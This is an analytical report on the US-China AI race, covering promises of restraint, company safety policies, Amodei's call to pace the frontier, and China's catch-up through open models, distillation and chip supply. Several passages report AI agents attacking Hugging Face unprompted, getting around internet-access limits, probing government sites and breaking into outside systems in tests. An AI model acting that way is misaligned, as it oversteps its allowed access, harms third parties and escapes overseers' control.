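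China might reasonably doubt that Congress would stop a determined president. In 2025, the Trump administration held that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme. New rules could also cause alarm, since a government that suddenly restricts AI weapons may seem to expect to have them. Patell and Guest think the reassurance would probably outweigh the alarm, because such rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

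### More speculative mechanisms

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms they mark as speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today, and they aren't sure it should.

In an escrow, a neutral third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then to break its promise. One solution is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country, where American developers could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them after a betrayal. Another is to return the deposit some time after the leader's AI reached an agreed level, which would give followers time to catch up safely. The deposit would have to be enormous, and a dominant state might try to take it back by force. Chips held abroad could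 also be attacked in a war, as data centres in the Gulf were when Iran bombed them.

An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. To be reassured, a rival would need to know that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could trigger them by faking an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace. It only has to detect its own location, which is much easier than determining who started a war.

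Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to do so. For example, a device might cut off power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly, in that United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a rival might fake evidence of a first strike and so use the device to disarm the United States.

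### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to protect the United States from a very damaging war, even one it would probably win. This is their answer to the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

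This is a good answer if the risk of preventive war is substantial. But Burdette and Demelash think the risk is low, and if they are right, the United States should not sacrifice much to reduce it. Diplomacy and better congressional oversight would still be worthwhile, but giving up control of US weapons or chips probably would not be.

A follower might also exploit the leader's willingness to make promises. If threatening preventive war won one promise, the follower could repeat the threat to get more, perhaps an end to chip export controls. Patell and Guest have no complete solution, but they propose that researchers focus on mechanisms suited only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Even a promise to respect sovereignty is open to dispute, because China considers Taiwan part of its territory and might say that American help for Taiwan broke the promise. A narrower promise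 not to threaten the Chinese state's survival would leave less room for dispute.

Another weakness is that only the leader makes a promise. A follower that later overtook the leader would be free to use the same power against it. Patell and Guest leave agreements between several countries for future research, but a catching-up developer has a strong interest in them. If the leader is the side more likely to attack, the follower's promise of restraint might do more to prevent a war than the leader's would, though the follower would have the same difficulty making its promise believable.

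### Resilience instead of trust

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose an approach that depends much less on trust. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to find ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their model is the set of developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. On RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast episode about the strategy, Mueller said that the belief in a winner-takes-all race was itself dangerous. Frelinger added that governments are acting on expectations about the future, which makes them unpredictable and easy to misunderstand.

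A promise of restraint works only if the follower believes the leader intends to keep it. For Rideout, the follower only has to believe that an attack would achieve little. Protection that halved an attack's chance of success would deter the uncertain follower in the earlier example, even without a promise.

But stronger protection doesn't reduce the follower's fear of what will happen if the leader wins, and it may tempt the follower to strike before the protection is ready. That is a reason to combine the two approaches, as Mazarr does in his Resilient Equilibrium strategy. Besides promising not to attack China's AI projects, the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. It would also work with China against shared threats, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. In case reassurance failed, it would keep enough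 ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

The strongest promises of restraint fit less well with Rideout. A foreclosure guarantee is convincing only if the leader can't undo it, but Frelinger and Mueller want to preserve as many options as possible for American leaders. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, likewise warns that a government loses options if it commits itself too early, but also if it commits too late.

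A follower can also protect itself by becoming more resilient, for example by preparing defences against the leader's future weapons. If this reduced the harm of trampling from 10 to 4, while the harm of a preventive war stayed at 2, the follower would have reason to attack only if it thought trampling more likely than not. A much less credible promise from the leader would then be enough to prevent an attack.

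## Company promises to stop, help or slow down

Companies, like governments, can promise restraint. The two best-known American AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have each published rules for what they will do if a rival is ahead or close behind. Most of these rules allow a company that is catching up to carry on. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of both companies also called for the whole industry to slow down, and commentators in China suspected a trick.

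### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

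In the models of shared risk, a follower that stops can make everyone safer if the leader then slows down. The Charter promises to help the leader as well as to stop, and with that help the leader would no longer need to fear that the follower might restart.

But the promise applies only if the rival is about to reach AGI first. Suppose a company is six months behind, expects to catch up within a year and thinks AGI is two years away. It can reasonably say that the rival is not about to beat it, and keep competing. The promise therefore matters most for a follower with little hope of winning.

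OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, whether it was close enough to success, and what counted as AGI. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI has never publicly acted on the promise, and it is unclear whether it would still honour it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and made safety their company's main selling point, yet OpenAI kept competing with it. OpenAI may not have broken its word, since it could deny that Anthropic was ahead or that AGI was near enough for the promise to apply. However, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI now favours a competitive ecosystem over a race with one winner, which is hard to reconcile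 with a promise to help one project finish.

### Matching a less careful rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, admit the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

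Under this rule, a company can relax its safeguards only if a rival has released something dangerous, not just because the rival is ahead. Two companies that both followed the rule couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But if a third company had no such rule, the others could lower their safeguards almost to its level.

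The case for the rule is that one company's caution achieves little if the danger already exists, which resembles Tan's argument about shared catastrophe. But two dangerous systems are usually worse than one. If the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's has a separate 1% chance, the total risk is about 11%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and its own risk rose to 5%, the total would be 14.5%. OpenAI would have to decide whether that increase was "meaningful" while it had a strong commercial reason to say no.

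### A pause that depends on a lead

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

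Under this rule, a follower doesn't have to pause until it has overtaken its rival and pulled clearly ahead. If every developer adopted the rule, two companies a month apart would carry on even if both thought their safeguards were inadequate. In "Racing to the Precipice", races that close are the most dangerous.

The rule also depends on what a company believes about its rivals, which keep their best models private. Two companies could each think the other was slightly ahead, and then neither would pause. The United States made a similar mistake in the missile race, when it wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead.

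Anthropic's reasoning is sound if it is more careful than the rival that would replace it at the front. But as with Tan's "saviour premium", most developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals.

### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

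By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt to training. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
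3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Rivals would find it hard to trust a slowdown without evaluators, although evaluators don't slow anything down themselves.

Amodei's treatment of China follows the same logic as Anthropic's February policy. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had similarly suggested that if the United States had a two-year lead, it might spend six months of it on safety. By November 2026 he put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

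A follower that is catching up therefore limits how far a leader of this kind will slow down. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and slows to three-quarters of its present speed while China continues as before. The lead shrinks by three months a year and is gone in three years. If China is also gaining three months a year by its own efforts, the lead lasts only eighteen months.

The calculation is too pessimistic if China keeps up partly by copying, because a copier will slow when the leader does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if judged by whether China could advance the frontier much further by itself.

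Other American executives supported the call but promised little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding them would not stop systems from causing trouble before release, as OpenAI's agents had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

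### What the companies had done by December

In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. It also keeps customer data and the design of its models off limits. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are giving less access than they promised because they have trade secrets to hide.

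On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic would slow some of its work. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to move more than 100 others. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

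The delay may cost Anthropic a good deal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay could use up nearly half its lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects it to make little difference to the arrival of dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. His model gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

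| Measure | Status | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one model's pretraining by six weeks | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | An experiment at Anthropic | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, if the wait continues while AI speeds up its own development |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later |

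If Lifland is right, the delay also gives Anthropic's rivals less of an opening than six weeks suggests.

At least one rival kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google may have planned the releases before September, so they don't show that it took advantage of anyone's restraint. But a follower that keeps releasing models while the leaders hold back can gain customers as well as catch up.

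OpenAI also paused some of its work, but for a different reason. In August, Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026), traced that decision to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

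These pauses were for repairs, and a company whose agents keep escaping has good reason to stop and fix the problem even if it has no rivals and has promised nothing. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop when its systems seemed to be under control. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence, because Amodei says in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that no security incident prompted it. Still, Anthropic had disclosed by September that its models had broken into outside systems four times during tests, so it too had recent reasons to be careful.

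### Why a warning can look like a tactic

A leader gains when its followers slow down, whether or not the danger is real, so its warning is weaker evidence of danger than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that the man calling for a slowdown runs the company that is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI company, objects that if rules were written for the largest developers, those developers would get to write them and keep others out.

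Chinese commentators went further. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), republished from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the industry analyst Ma Jihua says that a company struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, but predicts that no company will actually slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the warnings a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments have not bought them an overwhelming advantage. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), also from the Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University warning against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages.

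State media chose these commentators, so their remarks are poor evidence of what Chinese developers privately think. But the commentators could cite Amodei's own positions. He wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. He also wrote that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. In a paper on competition in 2028, Anthropic argued for a "commanding lead" over China, on the grounds that a close race would be destabilising. Bauschard replies that such a lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, which is the belief most likely to lead a follower to attack.

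Ma's prediction was too cynical, since Anthropic did delay its next model. Yet a catching-up developer could be wary of an equal slowdown even if everyone kept to it. Suppose it is six months behind and gains three months a year, so it expects to catch up in two years. If both sides halve their speed, it would spend four years behind. It loses nothing if all that matters is who reaches AGI first, because the leader is delayed too, but it does lose if the leader can use its advantage in the meantime, for example to win customers or strengthen an army.

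### A model of warnings between rivals

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this distrust. Two AI companies each have a private system that warns of danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means that a system stays as it was even after conditions have changed. In the model, companies are so afraid of losing their place that they would act only if the risk were very high, and even a compelling warning doesn't make them act together.

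An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a safety project costs a company 1 and would prevent a disaster that would cost it 10. Without a rival, the company should start the project if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the project would also let a rival overtake it, at a further cost of 3, the chance has to be above 40%. A warning that raised the company's estimate from 5% to 30% would then not justify starting the project. If both companies started their projects together, neither would be overtaken, so an estimate of 30% would justify the project.

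A company can also undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing only what makes the danger look worse. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. If the leader ran one test and reports an alarm, the follower should raise its estimate to about 47%. A follower that suspects the leader ran five independent tests and would report an alarm from any of them should raise its estimate only to about 21% after one reported alarm, even if the leader is honest and ran only one test.

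According to the paper, warnings are most credible when the rivals who receive them are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This is encouraging for a leader whose follower is catching up, because that follower may soon have a similar model and see the same behaviour in it. A distant follower has no such model and has to take the leader's word. But the close follower also has the most to gain by carrying on.

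### Whether costly steps can answer the suspicion

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. He disagrees with Amodei about how long safety work would take. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too.

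A large pause would be more convincing than a small one. Suppose a six-week delay would lose the leader 1 unit of value but have a 50% chance of persuading the follower to slow down, which would be worth 4 units to the leader. Even a leader that had made up the danger would accept the delay, because its expected gain of 2 units would exceed the loss. It would reject a pause that lost it 5 units, but an honest leader might accept one because it would also value the time to make its AI safer. Most of the costly signals that Patell and Guest consider lack that extra benefit.

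Verification could make a smaller sacrifice more persuasive. METR's staff can check whether Anthropic follows its stated practices, and they can say publicly if a redaction hides something important. Their findings may reassure OpenAI, which says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet comparable standards. They are less likely to reassure a Chinese company, which has little reason to trust an American organisation that Anthropic selected.

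A catching-up developer should find an agreed ceiling on AI capabilities easier to accept than an equal reduction in speed, because the leader would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while the follower caught up. OpenAI proposed rising ceilings of this kind on 30 November. It suggested measuring them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own results. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI did not say where the first ceiling should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't inspect, so a suspicious follower would again have to trust the leader's reports.

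## China's catch-up in AI, 2025–2026

American companies and officials who worry about a competitor catching up in AI usually have China in mind. China's incentives depend largely on whether it is catching up. News reports in 2025 and 2026 often said it was, but the measurements are less consistent.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between Chinese and American models on a given day by taking the best Chinese model so far and counting the time since an American model first beat its score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a gap of between four and fourteen months.

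Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which the developer controls. In October 2025 it put open models three months behind on average, and for the first months of 2026 it put them four months behind. These figures include American models such as Meta's Llama, which were some of the best open models of 2023 and 2024. That may be why the open-weight gap looks smaller than the Chinese one. Commentators often treat the figures as estimates for China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

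For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. In simulated multi-step attacks on whole networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Open models tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The result covers only one field and two models, and AISI's researchers say they can't use it to predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that American models made in April 2026.

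Even a correct lag in months can mislead, because it measures the time since the leader passed the follower's level rather than the time the follower needs to catch up. Suppose the best American and Chinese models both score 150, and an American company then releases one that scores 158. The next day, the Chinese model is only one day behind by Epoch's method, but it still has 8 points to make up. Eight points was the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower improving at that rate would need about seven months to reach the closed models' early-2026 level, although the measured lag was only four months.

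A small percentage gap between models' scores can mean a large difference in reliability. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June, after a gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. If one model gets 97% of steps right and another gets 94%, the second makes twice as many mistakes. On a 20-step job where every step has to be right, the first would succeed 54% of the time and the second 29%.

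These measures cover only part of the national gap because they count only released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap also includes computing power and revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

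| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
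| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

### Whether China is gaining

The gap between the best Chinese and American models has narrowed and widened more than once. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 3 points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index. By the end of that year, the best Chinese models were about 9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. None had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so China was about eight months behind.

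Chinese developers then released two strong models, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the price. But The Decoder reported that joint testing by the British and American governments found it well behind the leading American models at hacking.

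The autumn was worse for China. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October estimate that the best open model was six to seven months behind on hacking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on it, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though part of that difference came from a recent change in the tests. The article also says the general gap, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, might grow to nine.

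From early 2025 to December 2026, China roughly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, but it has not clearly narrowed the gap and may be slipping back. It is therefore a doubtful example of a catching-up developer. China's leaders may see it differently, since they can also read that the gap is 3%, a record low.

### Low prices, open models and wide use

DeepSeek claimed to have trained its breakthrough model for about $6 million. Investors took this as a sign that American companies were overspending, and Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in value in one day. Chinese developers have continued to compete on price. Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. OpenAI's budget model was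 nearly as cheap as Alibaba's, at $4.35.

Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that run Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a small company in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, but its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Giving models away also brings developers little money to build the next one.

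The Chinese government has put much of its effort into getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an "AI Plus" programme that aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Companies supply much of the investment. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. A country can benefit from this spending without having the world's best model, which makes second place more valuable.

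### The dispute over distillation

Developers often distil their own models, training a small model on a large one's outputs until it is almost as good. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model without permission. The copier gives the rival's model a great many tasks and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which saves much of the trial and error needed to find good ones.

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic described about 16 million exchanges between its models and Chinese developers, of which MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, mostly about coding. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges and said that Xiaomi had collected customers' coding sessions.

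Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's numbers come from its own records, which outsiders can't check. The number of exchanges is hard to explain as casual use, but it doesn't show how much the copier's model improved. It may also be hard to prove who did the copying. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data, so a developer could buy this data without opening an account.

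The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation shortens the American lead in AI. As ChinaTalk explains, IFP starts from the 16-fold American advantage in computing power, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments. It may also include the effects of other advantages of being second, such as buying training data months later at a tenth of the price.

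American companies now make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers collect 90–99% less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around these defences. Coding ability will be difficult to protect, because customers have to see the code a model writes, and a copier can run that code to check that it works.

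### When it pays to follow

Following can be more profitable than leading when imitation is cheap. Suppose a new model costs 100 to develop, while a follower can build a similar one six months later for 25. Leading is more profitable only if the six-month head start brings in more than the 75 the follower saves. If it brings in 60, the follower comes out 15 ahead.

A follower that copies the leader, like one that steals from it, has less reason to attack it. But it can't expect to win a race by copying alone, because it would move at the leader's speed and stay the same distance behind.

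That dependence weakens a common argument against an American slowdown. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months to test it. Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy, so they would lose about six months too, and the real gap might hardly change or might even grow. A slowdown that cut American developers' computing power would shrink their lead more, but by a smaller proportion than the cut. Their 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if together they are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would therefore remove about a quarter of the lead that comes from that advantage.

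But a follower can quickly lose the benefits of copying. If the new defences worked perfectly and IFP's estimate is right, the defences alone would increase China's lag from about six months to about thirteen.

### Export controls and the follower's response

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The controls are an attempt to widen the US lead in AI without force. Unlike bombing a data centre, they don't damage anything China already has, and the United States can lift them.

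Enforcement has been uneven. Chinese companies smuggled chips and rented computing power in other Asian countries, and the Trump administration has licensed some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200. In November 2026 the administration moved to restrict the renting with a new Commerce Department rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint.

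Some evidence suggests that controls slow China down. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu delayed new models because it could not get enough advanced chips. Chinese substitutes are much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion of the simplest AI calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion, so Huawei would need 25 chips to match one Rubin on this measure. The gap in memory speed is smaller, with Rubin moving data to and from memory about five times as fast.

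Critics of export controls say the controls push China to build what it can't buy. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. Nvidia has received few Chinese orders for the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips. Refusing the H200 is sensible for a follower that doesn't trust the leader, because Washington could withdraw the licence after Chinese companies had come to depend on the chip.

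Some critics add that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more inventive. DeepSeek's V4-Pro suggests great efficiency. AISI put the cost of one long hacking test at $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's models, although V4-Pro got less far. But Anson Ho of Epoch doubts that developers with few chips will find better methods faster than developers with many, who can run more experiments. Good ideas from China also spread to the United States.

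Supporters and critics of the export controls can both be right about different periods. The controls seem to slow Chinese AI now and speed up the Chinese chip industry later. Suppose they keep China six months further behind in AI for the next several years but lead it to produce competitive chips in 2031 instead of 2035. They would help the United States if the most important stage of AI came before 2031 and hurt it if that stage came later. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to support the controls.

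Controls also carry a danger, because a follower that is gaining can wait, but successful controls could make it expect to decline, as the American oil embargo did to Japan in 1941. The comparison is far from exact, since halving China's computing power would set it back only about three months by the calculation above. But if a leader combined tight controls with perfect defences against copying, the follower would lose both ways of keeping up.

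### Chips and the risk of war over Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed its factories would have hurt China as well as the United States. Export controls now block those sales, so China would lose less if the factories were destroyed and has less reason to avoid such a war.

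A follower might even see an advantage in blockading or invading Taiwan. American AI depends on a steady supply of Taiwanese chips, so either move would hurt the leader more, and the follower could attack the leader's AI project without touching American territory. Chinese leaders who feared permanent inferiority, as in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, might therefore value Taiwan more than they do now. The United States would also have more reason to defend the island, which would make any war larger.

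On the other hand, China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and an invasion would risk defeat, a collapse in trade and war with a nuclear power. A few months' progress in AI is a small gain compared with those risks. Victory would not give China the chips either, because TSMC's factories need machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, software from the United States and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Even if the factories were destroyed, American developers would keep the chips they already had. With 16 times China's computing power, they would stay ahead for years, until their chips wore out or Chinese factories caught up. An invasion would also cut off China's supply of new American models to learn from.

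TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so an attack on Taiwan will do less harm to American AI each year. In theory, that gives China a reason to attack early. But China's own chip industry is also improving, which gives it a reason to wait, and waiting would harm China much less than attacking. Chip dependence alone is therefore unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan. It is more likely to matter in a crisis that has already begun, when Chinese leaders are weighing how much they would lose if the crisis escalated.

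### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

The idea of a race took hold in Washington in 2017, after China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan is ambitious but doesn't mention superintelligence, while Chinese companies have been more explicit about their aims. Alibaba's CEO, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general AI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said he wants to build AGI.

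The Chinese government's statements on AI mostly emphasize self-reliance and practical use. In an April 2025 speech on AI to the Communist Party's leadership, Xi Jinping called for independent Chinese technology and a strong focus on applications, and the AI Plus targets are for adoption. The state may also have a secret superintelligence project, which American analysts could misjudge as they misjudged China's atomic bomb in 1964. But a serious attempt at superintelligence would need a huge number of AI chips, which Chinese companies are short of.

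American companies have had clear commercial reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they used China to argue against regulation and for government contracts. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. A commercial motive doesn't make such warnings false, and according to the article, some of the people giving them were sincere.

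Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* questions the advantages that are supposed to let China win. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of little use without chips. It trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Its vast stores of data are less valuable than they sound, because companies don't share them and recent progress depends more on specialised training data. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements.

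She also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier makes an American slowdown depend on the size of the lead, but if no lead ever feels large enough, a follower gains nothing by holding back to make the leader feel safer.

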